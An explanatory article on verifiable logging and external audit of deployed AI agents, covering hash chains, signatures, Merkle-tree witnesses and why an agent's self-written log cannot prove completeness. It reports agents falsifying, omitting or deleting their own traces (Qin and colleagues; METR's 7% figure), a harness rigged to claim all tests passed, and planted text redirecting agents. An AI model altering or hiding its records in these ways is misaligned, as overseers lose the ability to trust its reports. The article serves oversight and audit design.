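# Verifiable logging and external audit of actions taken by deployed AI systems

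## What does it mean to log and audit an AI system's actions?

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools, such as by sending email, editing files, running code or calling another organisation's online service. Logging its actions means recording them as they happen. Auditing the agent means having an independent party test a claim, such as "a person approves every external email", against the records. Verifiable logging is the set of methods that let a reader check a record without trusting whoever wrote it. Most of these methods come from computer security, where engineers have long had to protect logs against intruders. The idea of audit comes largely from accounting.

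The need for such records grows as people supervise agents less. Someone who hands over a task and walks away can't interrupt the agent before it does something consequential, as someone following each step could, and so depends on the surrounding software to enforce the limits and keep the evidence. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, call this the reduced-supervision paradox: agents become more useful as people inspect them less, and accountability then depends more on whatever replaces the inspection.

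### One email, from request to delivery

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a firm whose agent is allowed to read one folder of documents, summarise it and email documents to people outside the firm. Zhao constructed the records for teaching and ran no agent. On 4 March 2026 the agent sends an email with an attachment, labelled tx-19. Different parties can record something at each step.

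1. An employee types the request into a chat window. The chat software can store the request, and the employee can keep a copy.
2. The harness, which is the software that runs the model, combines the request with standing instructions, text from the folder and a list of available tools, and passes all of it to the model. The harness can record what it passed on. If another company hosts the model, that company can record it too.
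3. The model returns text containing a tool call, meaning the name of a tool (here, one for sending email) and its arguments (here, the recipient and the attachment). No email exists yet. The harness and the model's host can both record the call.
4. An authorisation server, a separate system that issues permissions, logs at 10:02:11 that a signed-in user approved a permission for this recipient and this exact attachment.
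5. The harness carries out the call, and the agent's log gains an entry at 10:02:14. The message goes to the firm's mail gateway, through which every external email must pass. The gateway logs the delivery at 10:02:15.
6. The recipient's mail server, at another organisation, accepts the message and can keep its own log of the arrival.

Mail servers also record a message's receipt in the message itself. RFC 1123, an older internet standard reproduced in Connected's *5.2.8 DATA Command*, requires every receiving server to add a "Received" line at the top of the message and forbids mail programs to change lines added by earlier servers. The later RFC 5321 still requires the line, as quoted in the mailing-list thread *return-path vs delivered-to* (2021). So a record of tx-19 exists outside the firm even if the firm didn't plan for one.

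That outside record is limited, however. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) points out that whoever runs an agent generally has access to all its outputs, while the provider of a tool sees only what concerns its own service. The harness can record the request, the reading of the folder and every step the model takes, while the recipient's server holds only one message and the time it arrived. The fullest record therefore tends to come from the party being audited.

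### Roles

The owner, here the firm, is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts and who has authority to stop it. The operator runs the agent's software and servers. A firm that installs the agent on its own machines is both owner and operator, but if it rents the agent from a vendor, the vendor is the operator. Developers build the model or the harness around it. In Chan and colleagues' terms, a "deployer" operates the system and serves it to "users". They note that the deployer and developer can be different companies, as when Microsoft put GPT-4, which OpenAI developed, into its products.

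An external administrator is a party outside the operator that controls the record's storage, access and alarms but cannot direct the agent. An auditor is an independent party that tests stated claims about the agent against the records. Separating duties in this way is a long-standing practice in computer security. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) handbook *An Introduction to Computer Security* says that staff who manage access to a system may not need access to its audit logs.

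An audit does not have to be done by an outsider. NIST's glossary entry *audit* defines it as a systematic, independent and documented process that weighs evidence against criteria, but the entry also covers internal audits, which an organisation may conduct on itself. When an operator announces that it has audited its agent, the audit may therefore have been internal.

### Recording, watching and testing

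A log is a chronological record of events and may cover many tasks and agents. A trace is the step-by-step record of one agent run, with its inputs, tool calls and results. According to NIST's handbook, an event record should give the time, user, command and result. The handbook also recommends keeping the command's parameters. In its example, a user tries to delete a log file, and an entry that names the file is much more useful than one that shows only a delete command. Similarly, an agent's "sent email" entry is of little use without the recipient and the attachment. The handbook's sample log from a mail system gives the sender, recipient, size, delay and status, but nothing about the content. In Zhao's case, the entries also include a fingerprint of the attachment, so a reader can later confirm which document was sent.

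Monitoring means examining actions as they happen, with the chance to step in, and it does not require a stored log. Chan and colleagues compare it to a messaging service whose filter deletes harmful messages instantly, whether or not the service keeps the chats. They add that some cloud providers offer certain customers language models without logging, while still monitoring for abuse. Monitoring catches only what a monitor can recognise on the spot, such as a breached permission or a leak of sensitive information. Detecting harm that builds up over months requires records that last as long. People also cannot do much of the monitoring by hand. Well before agents existed, NIST judged manual review in real time "almost never feasible" on large multi-user systems.

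An audit starts from a claim and a standard for judging it. On 6 March the agent in Zhao's case sends another email, tx-23, to a press address. The agent's chat interface logs a confirmation under the user's account, and the gateway logs the delivery, but the authorisation server's log contains no permission for this email. Each record looks unremarkable on its own. An auditor can find the violation only by comparing the records with the firm's written policy, which requires prior permission from the server for every external email with an attachment. The finding also depends on the server's log being complete for the period.

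Public documents about agents describe how actions are recorded far more often than how they are judged. Shi and DiFranzo reviewed 63 such documents, including 46 research papers and 17 engineering, documentation, security and governance sources. Of these, 37 clearly showed monitoring traces, 4 clearly showed that whatever checks the result is independent, and 1 clearly showed a way for affected people to challenge an action. Shi and DiFranzo chose sources rich in technical detail and counted only what those sources disclose, so the figures cannot be used to estimate how many operators have such checks in private.

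The idea of logging a system's actions for later investigation came to AI from robotics. *The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposed that robots and autonomous systems carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, so that investigators could find out how and why a robot caused an accident. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) wanted outsiders to be able to verify what developers claim about their systems. They listed audit trails as one means, judged them not yet mature for AI, and urged standards bodies to develop audit trail requirements for safety-critical uses. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) set out a draft standard for the robot recorder, in which data flow only from robot to recorder and new records overwrite the oldest once storage is full. Chan and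 colleagues (2024) assessed three measures for AI agents already in use, namely real-time monitoring, identifiers that show which agent took part in an interaction, and activity logs that both deployers and tool providers would keep.

### Four questions, and the tools that answer two of them

A reader who receives the firm's records can ask who wrote them, whether anyone has changed them since, whether anything is missing, and whether every other reader sees the same version. Digital signatures help establish who wrote the records, and hashes help detect later changes. Neither reveals an event that was never recorded, so finding that gap requires a record from a different writer. To confirm that they all see the same version, readers need to compare what they received. Engineers support this comparison with Merkle trees (hashes arranged so that short proofs suffice) and independent witnesses.

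A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. According to NIST's glossary entry *Cryptographic hash function*, nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, or two different inputs that produce the same output. The string can therefore be used to identify the file. For tx-19, the permission includes the attachment's hash, and the gateway computes the hash of the file it actually delivers. The two hashes match, which shows that the gateway delivered the file the user approved, and neither log needs to contain the document. A non-cryptographic hash, such as the one specified in the 2022 draft by Winfield and colleagues, can reveal accidental damage to a record but is no defence against forgery.

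A digital signature uses a pair of linked keys. The holder of the private key signs, and anyone with the public key can check the result. According to NIST's glossary entry *digital signature*, a proper signature verifies where the data came from, shows that they are unaltered, and makes it hard for the signer to disown them. *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* (Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy, 2011) describes how the owner of an internet domain can claim some responsibility for an email by signing it. According to the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2018), the signer hashes the body of the message, hashes selected headers together with that first hash, and signs the result. If the firm signs its mail this way, the recipient of tx-19 holds a copy that the firm would struggle to deny. The signature shows which key signed the message but is no evidence that what the message says is true.

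A hash chain extends the fingerprint from one file to a whole log. Write H for the hash function and e₁, e₂, e₃ for the entries. Starting from a fixed value h₀, each new hash takes in the previous one:

h₁ = H(h₀, e₁), h₂ = H(h₁, e₂), h₃ = H(h₂, e₃)

Suppose someone later edits the second entry to hide where a document went. The hashes below are invented and only four characters long; a real SHA-256 hash, a common type, has 64.

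| Entry | As first written | Hash | After the edit | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the summary | 7c1e | Read the summary | 7c1e |
| 2 | Emailed it to a journalist | b940 | Emailed it to counsel | 51aa |
| 3 | Closed the task | 2fd8 | Closed the task | e603 |

If the forger changes only the text, a checker who recomputes the second hash gets 51aa where the log has b940. If the forger replaces that hash too, the third no longer matches, because 2fd8 was computed from b940. If the forger recomputes every hash to the end, the log is consistent with itself, but it now ends in e603, so anyone who noted 2fd8 beforehand can see that the history has changed. If nobody outside the forger's reach kept that value, the change can't be detected from the chain alone.

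*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes how to protect old entries on a machine that an attacker may later capture. The logging machine shares a starting key A₀ with a trusted machine. For entry j, the logging machine computes the chain value and then a keyed checksum of that value, which only a holder of key Aⱼ can produce. It then replaces the key with its hash, Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ), and erases the old one. An attacker who breaks in after entry t finds only the next key and cannot reverse the hash to recover earlier keys. The trusted machine can regenerate every key from A₀ and check the whole log. The scheme detects tampering afterwards but cannot prevent deletion. No scheme can protect entries written after the takeover, because the attacker then controls what the machine logs.

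### Who might want a false record

An agent can produce a false record without anyone intending it. A faulty agent may log an email as sent when the gateway refused it, or skip an entry after a crash. A misaligned agent, which pursues something other than what its owner asked for, may leave out or reword the steps that would expose it. Shi and DiFranzo warn that a system may also generate the explanation and validation of its own action, in which case the same falsehood can appear in all three.

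Outside attackers have the most familiar motive for tampering with logs. NIST's handbook mentions intruders who modify audit records to "cover their tracks". With AI agents, an attacker may not have to break into the firm's machines, because text planted in a document the agent reads can redirect the agent. The attacker then has good reason to want that document, or the record of the agent reading it, deleted.

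Operators may want to alter a log to avoid blame, for example when a client's confidential file has gone to the wrong address and a contract or lawsuit depends on whose fault it was. Schneier and Kelsey already listed among their applications a computer whose controller intends to "rewrite history". An operator is also in a good position to alter the log, since it runs the harness and the storage and often holds the signing key.

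The owner's motive is the least obvious of these. Chan and colleagues value activity logs partly because the logs can tie an agent's behaviour to its user's specific choices. An employee who told the agent to email a file to a journalist may therefore want that instruction left out of the log, so that the email looks like the agent's mistake.

How well a hash chain or a changing key protects a log depends heavily on who is forging it. An intruder who breaks in during June cannot alter May's entries without detection, provided the machine erased its old keys. An operator who has run the machine from the start could have copied every key before it was erased, and could then produce a complete false history that passes verification, unless someone else kept an earlier hash or their own record.

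## Why is a log kept by the agent or its operator weak evidence?

A log has integrity if nobody has altered, reordered or removed an entry since the writer committed it. It is complete if every action in scope has an entry. Hash chains and signatures protect only integrity, because the writer computes them from the entries it chose to make. An agent or operator can therefore leave out an entry, sign the rest and hand over a log that passes every hash and signature check.

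Accountants have long distinguished "occurrence" (the recorded events happened) from "completeness" (the books record every event). The distinction appears in ISA 315, an international auditing standard, and Zhao applies it to AI agents. To test completeness, an auditor starts from documents written by others, such as third-party confirmations, and checks that each transaction in them appears in the company's books. Auditors normally have no such documents to check an agent's log against.

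*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), whose framework Zhao extends, grades a log's integrity on a four-step scale: no protection, append-only, hash-chained and signed. It separately measures the share of the agent's relevant actions that the log contains, so a log can reach the top of the integrity scale with half of those actions missing.

### Stating a claim that records can settle

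Whether anyone can check a statement about an agent depends first on its wording. In Zhao's definition, a claim is auditable when it specifies four things:

1. the policy, and which version of it
2. the actions and the period covered
3. the records needed, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
4. the decision rule that turns the records into a verdict

The claim "our agent is safe" fails this test before anyone opens a log. Zhao adapts the four-point list from assurance work, where an accountant must check before accepting a job whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence can be obtained. The parties settle all four points before they see a verdict, so neither side can pick a rule to fit the result.

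The decision rule allows three verdicts. A claim that every action met a policy is *contradicted* when the records establish that an authenticated action in scope broke the policy. It is *supported* when there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and each action conforms. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the missing record. Nian and colleagues show how easily this happens. If a policy depends on a field that the log's format lacks, an auditor can't determine whether the agent complied, however many entries there are. For instance, an auditor can't tell from a log of ten thousand emails without their recipients whether any of them left the firm.

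The firm in the March email case states that "a person approves every external email". Zhao rewrites this as a claim that every time the agent emailed an attachment to an external address in March 2026, the email met version 3 of policy P-7. Under P-7, the authorisation server must have issued a permission that names the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must have approved it before the email went out. Permissions that the agent obtains on its own behalf don't count. One permission may cover several documents for the same recipient. The auditor needs the agent's log, which the operator supplies; the server's log of permissions, which the firm's identity team exports; and the mail gateway's delivery log, which the IT department exports.

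The rewritten claim is narrower than the firm's statement because it leaves out emails without attachments. Even if an auditor fully supported the claim, the firm's statement would still be unproven.

### The March claim in five states of evidence

Zhao's constructed case illustrates the reasoning and measures nothing. Each of its five states gives the auditor different evidence.

In State A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step and an email tool with no limit on recipients. The auditor can already conclude that the agent is able to email any address, although its task involves only one outside lawyer. But the configuration doesn't show which emails the agent sent, so the auditor can't determine whether the claim about March is true.

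In State B, the auditor has the three logs for tx-19, the email of 4 March, and they show the same approval, recipient and attachment. The email met the policy. The March claim remains open because the auditor has so far matched only one of the month's deliveries.

State C concerns tx-23, the email to a press address. It has a chat confirmation, but the server's log contains no permission for it. If that log is complete for the period in which someone could have granted permission, the email broke P-7 and the whole March claim is contradicted. The chat confirmation doesn't change this. Zhao cites a September 2026 draft on agent identity from the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, under which a local confirmation is not authorisation by itself. The employee may still have meant to send the email, but the records are not enough to establish this.

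In State D, the agent's entry for another email, tx-31, lists no permission and lacks the shared identifier that would link it to the other logs. The firm lost the server's log for that hour during a storage migration. No surviving record contains a permission, but one may have existed and been lost with the log. The verdict on this email is therefore undecidable, and reporting a violation would be a mistake. The auditor reports the lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping.

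State E matters most for self-written logs. The agent's log is hash-chained and signed, and it passes its checks. It lists three external emails with attachments, while the gateway's log lists four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route it doesn't log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The server's log has no permission matching the fourth email. This email's case too can't be decided until another record, such as the gateway's note of which program sent it, identifies the sender.

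### Why an intact log cannot support the claim

The auditor in State E learns of the fourth email only because the gateway kept its own record. Zhao proves that without such a record, no method of reading the agent's log can establish that nothing is missing. If the log lists two emails, *a* and *b*, both with valid permissions, at least two histories are consistent with it.

| | History 1 | History 2 |
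|---|---|---|
| Emails the agent sent | *a*, *b* | *a*, *b*, *c* |
| Emails without permission | none | *c* |
| Agent's log | *a*, *b* | *a*, *b* |
| Hash chain and signature | verify | verify |
| Gateway's log | *a*, *b* | *a*, *b*, *c* |
| "Every email had permission" | true | false |

The proof then goes as follows:

1. An auditor who reads only the agent's log sees the same entries in both histories, so a fixed decision rule gives the same verdict in both.
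2. "Supported" would be wrong in History 2.
3. "Contradicted" would be wrong in History 1.
4. A rule that never returns a wrong verdict must therefore return "undecidable".

The same argument applies to every log that the audited party writes alone. Such a log cannot support the claim that no violation occurred, however long and detailed it is, because the writer could have omitted a violation and produced an identical log. Signatures and hash chains don't help, because they cover only the entries that were recorded. Depositing the log's latest hash with an outsider doesn't solve this problem either, since the outsider would hold the correct hash of an incomplete log.

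The same argument applies to approvals. If the agent's own log is the only record that a person approved an email, the log could be identical even if nobody had approved it.

The gateway's log does distinguish the two histories, because *c* appears in only one of them. The log shows that *c* went out, but to show that *c* lacked permission, the auditor also needs a complete log from the authorisation server.

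Refuting a claim is much easier than supporting it. The March claim covers every email, so tx-23, which went out without permission, is enough to refute it if the server's log is complete. Supporting it requires the auditor to match every delivery. If the gateway had logged 400 such emails in March and the auditor had matched 399, the claim would still be undecidable. An operator's own log is therefore better evidence against the operator than for it, because it can reveal a violation but can't rule one out.

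### Where the model's assumptions may fail

Zhao's model assumes that the audited party may omit actions but never records one it didn't take. Real software can do both. Self-written logs remain weak evidence without this assumption, because more histories fit a given log if its writer can invent entries as well as omit them. Refutation also becomes harder. In State C, the gateway shows that an email left the firm, and the agent's own entry ties the email to the agent. If that entry could be invented, a person might have sent the email and planted the entry to blame the agent. The auditor would then need independent evidence of the sender, as in State E.

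The model also assumes that the independent writers are accurate and outside the audited party's control. In the March case, those writers are the identity team and the IT department, which belong to the same firm as the agent's team. Their records may satisfy a manager who suspects the agent's team, but a client who suspects the whole firm has much less reason to accept them and would want a record from another organisation. The model also assumes that an approval logged under someone's account came from that person, which would be false if somebody else had logged it using a stolen password.

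Even an accurate second record covers only the actions that pass through the system keeping it. If the agent can send mail without using the gateway, the gateway's log will miss those emails. Zhao therefore presents an independent record as necessary for support, but doesn't claim it is sufficient.

Zhao did not test the method on real records. The chapter proposes a test in which researchers would plant known violations, delete fields or whole records, re-sign the trimmed log and count the right and wrong verdicts.

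### A hash chain over a false record

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, report an experiment that comes close to part of that test. They added a hash chain over the record kept by aider, a harness for coding agents, and modified aider to falsify that record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a paragraph the model never produced, claiming that every test had passed.

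A separate process kept a ledger outside the harness, logging each request to the model, each reply, and the processes started and files changed on the machine. A program then compared the ledger with the harness's record to find omissions, which appear only in the ledger, and fabrications or rewrites, which appear only in the record.

The harness's hash chain verified on all 28 runs despite the false records. The comparison with the outside ledger flagged all 28.

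The hash chain was bound to fail here because it covered whatever the harness wrote. The comparison's success is more informative, although 28 runs of one harness with planted falsehoods are an easy test. Dai and colleagues also ran harder tests. In one, they ran three harnesses a total of 84 times with a different vendor's model, set the comparison rules in advance, and altered one item in copies of 66 of the records. The comparison caught 64 of the alterations and flagged none of the 84 originals. It caught 109 of 115 altered records in an earlier set, but with only the exemptions named in advance, it would have wrongly flagged 37 of the 115 originals. The researchers reduced that to one by adding exemptions after reading the records.

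Reading a record carefully was a poor substitute for comparing it with a second one. Dai and colleagues gave altered and unaltered records to three AI models and to human readers. The model they rate best flagged 49% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 5% of the unaltered ones. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% and 10% respectively. When the researchers asked two of the models whether the aider records were faithful, neither could distinguish records with a missing reply from faithful ones.

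The same comparison also revealed omissions that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, another coding harness, accepts one tool call at a time. It rejects any reply that contains several, prompts the model for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or one other reason, replies were missing from the record in 19 of 28 runs of the unmodified software, although each record still looked complete and orderly.

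Dai and colleagues examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three frameworks kept an append-only log written by the software itself, and the other 13 kept no such log. An AI model scored the frameworks, and a model from a second vendor re-judged all 16 and also found no record that an outsider could check in this way.

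An outside ledger can record false results if it monitors only one place. In a further test, the researchers made a harness change a failed test result to a pass before the model or the record received it, so the ledger's copy of the model's traffic was also false. The part of the ledger that monitored the machine had logged the test program's exit code, which signals success or failure. This revealed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. For an agent that sends email, the equivalent place to monitor is the mail gateway, where the action takes effect.

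### Agents that alter their own traces

*LLM Agents Can Easily Tamper With Their Own Traces* (Qin, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) found that nine of the ten agent products tested could alter their own traces when they had full access to the machine. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an investigation for the AI evaluation organisation METR, found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated.

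Neither figure is strong evidence of motive. Qin and colleagues explicitly asked the agent to tamper in some trials, so the nine-in-ten result shows that these products can tamper, not how often they would do so unasked. The METR transcripts came from agents involved in a single incident, so 7% isn't a rate for agents in general. The investigators also relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary published under the same title, says that the falsifications were easy to notice and that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". The agents were usually concerned about an automatic scorer that they wrongly believed would read their transcripts.

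Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, thinks that current AI systems are still relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour, since recent incidents left plenty of evidence. He nevertheless recommends treating an agent's transcripts as untrusted input and the systems that record them as critical to security. This advice applies whatever the cause of a missing entry, because the gap in the log is the same whether it comes from a bug, an instruction or a wish to conceal something.

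Erasable records may also make audits less of a deterrent. Market Business News' *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* describes an economic model by Joshua Gans and Richard Holden in which occasional random audits can deter every type of agent, but only if evidence of a violation survives attempts to conceal it, the agent doesn't know in advance which actions will be audited, and the penalties are strong enough. In this model, more frequent audits deter some violations but give the remaining violators more reason to hide theirs. The result is theoretical, and nobody has yet measured the effect in deployed agents.

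### Do ordinary access controls solve the problem?

If the operator denies the agent write access to the log's storage, neither the agent nor an intruder who controls only the agent can edit or delete old entries. In the incident that METR investigated, agents changed some logs within their reach, but Greenblatt reports no successful edit to the source of the transcripts, at least in the days under review.

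The protection depends on how strict the operator's permission settings are. When Qin and colleagues repeated their tests with tighter settings, several products tampered far less, but one still deleted its traces in all 20 relevant trials. Qin and colleagues recommend recording the model's traffic on a server outside the agent's machine that stops forwarding messages whenever it fails to record them. They acknowledge that this server would miss any traffic that took another route.

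Access controls can't stop the harness from omitting log entries or writing false ones, because the harness needs write access to the log. The 28 false records from aider and the missing replies from SWE-agent all arose as the harnesses wrote their logs, without any unauthorized access.

Such controls also offer little protection against the operator, whose staff set them. The software that filled Dai and colleagues' ledger could add rows but not change or delete them, though the database's owner could still lift that restriction or empty the table. As a check on themselves, the researchers retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. This check is possible only if the provider keeps copies, which Qin and colleagues note that some customers' contracts may forbid.

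Access controls make sense for an owner who worries about the agent but trusts the people who run it. A client or regulator who doubts the operator needs a record that the operator does not control, because they can't tell from the log which permissions were in force when the operator wrote it.

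## How do independent witnesses expose a rewritten log?

An operator who rewrites a whole hash chain and signs it again can be caught only if someone else kept an earlier hash. Witnesses are independent parties who routinely keep such hashes. Each witness stores the last summary of the log that it signed, and signs a new one only after checking that the new log contains the old one unchanged.

The summary, called a checkpoint, contains the number of entries in the log, one hash that covers them all, and the operator's signature. *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) describes a witness protocol in which a checkpoint takes 112 bytes: 32 for the hash, 8 for the number of entries, 8 for the time and 64 for the signature. A witness can therefore store checkpoints without storing the log. But with a plain hash chain, the witness would have to process every new entry before signing, and a reader checking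 one old entry would have to process every entry written after it.

### Short proofs from a tree of hashes

A Merkle tree avoids most of this work. The operator hashes the entries, combines the hashes in pairs, combines the results in pairs, and continues until one value remains. For a log of eight entries whose hashes are L₁ to L₈, the operator computes:

P = H(L₁, L₂), Q = H(L₃, L₄), R = H(L₅, L₆), S = H(L₇, L₈)

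T = H(P, Q), U = H(R, S)

root = H(T, U)

The checkpoint includes the root. Changing any entry changes its hash and each value above it, up to the root.

An inclusion proof shows that an entry belongs to the log. Suppose a client's lawyer has the checkpoint for eight entries and a copy of entry 3, which records tx-19, the email of 4 March. The operator supplies three hashes, L₄, P and U. The lawyer hashes the entry to get L₃, combines it with L₄ to get Q, combines P with Q to get T, and combines T with U. If the result equals the root in the checkpoint, the entry was in the log that the operator signed. The lawyer doesn't need to see the other seven entries. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

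A consistency proof shows that a later log extends an earlier one. When the log had four entries, its root was T. If a witness signed that checkpoint, the operator can prove that the eight-entry log is consistent with it by sending one hash, U. The witness computes H(T, U) and compares it with the new root. If the operator had altered entry 2 after the witness signed, the left half of the tree would no longer produce T. The operator would then need a false U for which H(T, U) still equals the new root, and nobody can feasibly find one if the hash function is sound.

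Most log sizes are less convenient. When the log grows from six entries to eight, the operator sends R, S and T. The witness first checks that H(T, R) equals the old root, then that H(T, H(R, S)) equals the new one. The proof still grows only with the number of levels in the tree.

### Two histories for two readers

A reader who checks consistency each week can be sure that nobody has rewritten the log since the first check, but can't tell whether others see the same log. Suppose a confidential document leaks. The firm shows its client a log in which the agent sent the document to counsel, and shows its insurer one in which the agent sent it to a journalist. In this attack, called a split view, both logs grow consistently and have valid signatures.

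Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, describe a recorder for AI agents and test it by forking its log at ten points. Neither the hash chain nor the Merkle tree revealed any of the forks. Each branch was valid on its own, so someone has to compare the branches to detect a fork.

Witnesses compare checkpoints on readers' behalf. *Think Global, Act Local* argues that direct comparison between readers is hard to implement and doesn't scale. If enough witnesses have signed one history, a conflicting history can't get enough honest signatures, so readers will reject it.

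### What a witness does, and what it never checks

*Transparency Log Witness Protocol* specifies the exchange between an operator and a witness. Several public witnesses use it.

1. The operator sends its new checkpoint, the size of the last checkpoint that this witness signed, and a consistency proof of at most 63 hashes, about two kilobytes.
2. The witness verifies the operator's signature against the keys it trusts for that log. It rejects logs it doesn't know.
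3. The witness compares the old size with its own record. If they differ, it refuses and returns the size it has, so that the operator can prepare the right proof.
4. The witness verifies the consistency proof. If the log hasn't grown, the old and new roots must be identical.
5. The witness stores the new checkpoint.
6. The witness returns a cosignature, meaning its own signature on the operator's checkpoint, with the time.

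The witness must store the checkpoint before it replies, and must compare and store in one indivisible step. Otherwise, if two requests arrive together, the witness might approve a small checkpoint and a larger one, store the larger, and then overwrite it with the smaller. The operator could then obtain a signature on a different continuation from the smaller checkpoint.

The operator attaches the cosignatures to the checkpoint, and a reader can verify them later without contacting anyone. An operator who rewrites an old entry cannot produce a valid proof, so an honest witness refuses to sign. The protocol lets witnesses keep failed requests because they may be useful evidence. Two checkpoints of the same size with different roots, both signed by the operator, show that the operator signed two histories. A bad proof alone is weaker evidence, since faulty software could also produce one.

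A witness never reads the entries. *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, from transparency.dev, gives the example of a log of firmware (the software built into devices), where a witness can't tell whether the listed firmware is legitimate. Auditors or monitors read the log and check its contents. If the firm's agent logs "emailed to counsel" when the message went to a journalist, every witness will still cosign the log. They will also cosign it if the email is left out, since finding an omission requires a record from a different writer. A witness's first signature is no evidence of what the operator did earlier, because the witness has no older checkpoint to compare the new one with.

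### How many signatures are enough?

Some witnesses may be dishonest and sign both histories. Suppose a reader's list has n witnesses and the reader requires k signatures. The rule for choosing k follows from counting:

1. For two readers to accept conflicting histories, each history needs k signatures, which makes 2k in total.
2. There are only n witnesses, so at least 2k − n of them must have signed both.
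3. An honest witness never signs two conflicting histories, so all of these witnesses are dishonest.
4. If f witnesses are dishonest and 2k − n is greater than f, the two histories cannot both be accepted.

With 15 witnesses and 10 required signatures, at least 5 witnesses would have to sign both histories. The policy therefore tolerates up to 4 dishonest witnesses. It also tolerates up to 5 offline witnesses, because the other 10 can still supply enough signatures.

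| Signatures required out of 15 | Witnesses that must sign both histories | Dishonest witnesses tolerated | Offline witnesses tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| 10 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 11 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| 13 | 11 | 10 | 2 |
| 15 | 15 | 14 | 0 |

These allowances can't be added together, because dishonest witnesses can also refuse to sign. If 4 of them do, a 10-of-15 policy fails as soon as a second honest witness goes offline.

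Niels Möller, a developer of the open-source logging system Sigsum, applies a stricter test. Any group of dishonest witnesses too small to block the log by refusing to sign should also be too small to split it. This requires k to be more than two-thirds of n, so a log with 15 witnesses needs 11 signatures rather than 10. A system also needs at least four witnesses before it can operate with one missing. Möller shows that a 5-of-8 policy tolerates only one dishonest witness, even though five is a majority.

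An attacker who controls a log and one witness can defeat a policy that requires signatures from only 8 of 15 witnesses. Möller described the attack in an exchange with Dahlberg (2025), who had suggested that threshold for one Sigsum log. The attacker shows one history to seven honest witnesses and a conflicting history to the other seven, then has the corrupt witness sign both, so each history gets eight signatures. Möller still accepted the policy as a reasonable starting point because the 15 witnesses were devices with a common source of software updates, and he thought the easiest attack on one of them could compromise them all.

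The counting also assumes that readers use the same list of witnesses. The proof in *Think Global, Act Local* rules out a split view between a reader and a mirror, which keeps a full copy of the log, only if both use the same witnesses. If the client's and the insurer's lists share no witnesses, the firm can show each list's witnesses a different history, even if every witness signs honestly.

The software that checks the evidence must also count its sources correctly. According to INCIBE's vulnerability notice *CVE-2026-49834* (2026), the verification library sigstore-go counted signatures without separating them by issuing authority, so one compromised log could satisfy a requirement for evidence from several logs. Version 1.2.0 fixed the flaw.

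Even with a sound threshold, a monitor may receive an old checkpoint. Design notes by Sigsum (2021) describe an attack in which a monitor keeps getting a checkpoint that predates the suspicious entries. Nobody can prove misconduct afterwards, because every signature on the checkpoint is genuine. One remedy is to have witnesses roughly verify a timestamp, so that the monitor can reject checkpoints that are too old. The age limit depends on the log, since some logs issue a checkpoint every six hours, while a year-old checkpoint may be legitimate in a very slow one. *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* requires a timestamp on every cosignature but leaves open how monitors should reliably get fresh checkpoints.

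### From web certificates to witness networks

Witnessing combines several older ideas. Schneier and Kelsey's secure logging scheme, which they extended in 1999, protected only entries written before an intruder captured the machine. Bindschaedler and colleagues adopt the same limit for their agent recorder. Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach's 2009 tamper-evident logs used Merkle trees to keep proofs short.

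Certificate Transparency brought such logs into everyday use on the web. A browser trusts a website's certificate because a certificate authority has vouched for it, so a wrongly issued certificate can let an impostor pose as the site. IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* describes public logs in which anyone can look for suspect certificates. Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority, submits every certificate it issues to such logs, according to its *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs*.

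Unlike most agent logs, Certificate Transparency also has a way to deal with missing entries. Its designers intended browsers eventually to refuse any certificate that doesn't appear in a log, which would force certificate authorities to log every certificate. The firm's email log has no such protection, because the recipient's mail server accepts tx-19 whether or not the agent recorded it. An agent's operator would face similar pressure only if the services the agent calls required proof of logging before they acted.

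The CoSi protocol of 2016 made witnesses part of the signing process. An authority sends a proposed statement to its witnesses, collects their cosignatures and publishes them with the statement. A reader then checks whether enough of the right witnesses have signed.

Public witness networks are still new. *Named policies for Sigsum* (Rudberg, 2026) describes Sigsum's first ready-made policy for production use, sigsum-generic-2025-1, which has two logs and three witnesses. Glasklar Teknik and Mullvad VPN each run a log and a witness, and Tillitis runs the third witness.

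Google's TrustFabric team developed ArmoredWitness, a small device that custodians around the world can plug in and maintain. According to transparency.dev, 15 are in place. Their hardware and software are open to inspection, and a public log lists their firmware updates. The devices replaced OmniWitness, an earlier network whose volunteers had trouble keeping software and lists of logs up to date.

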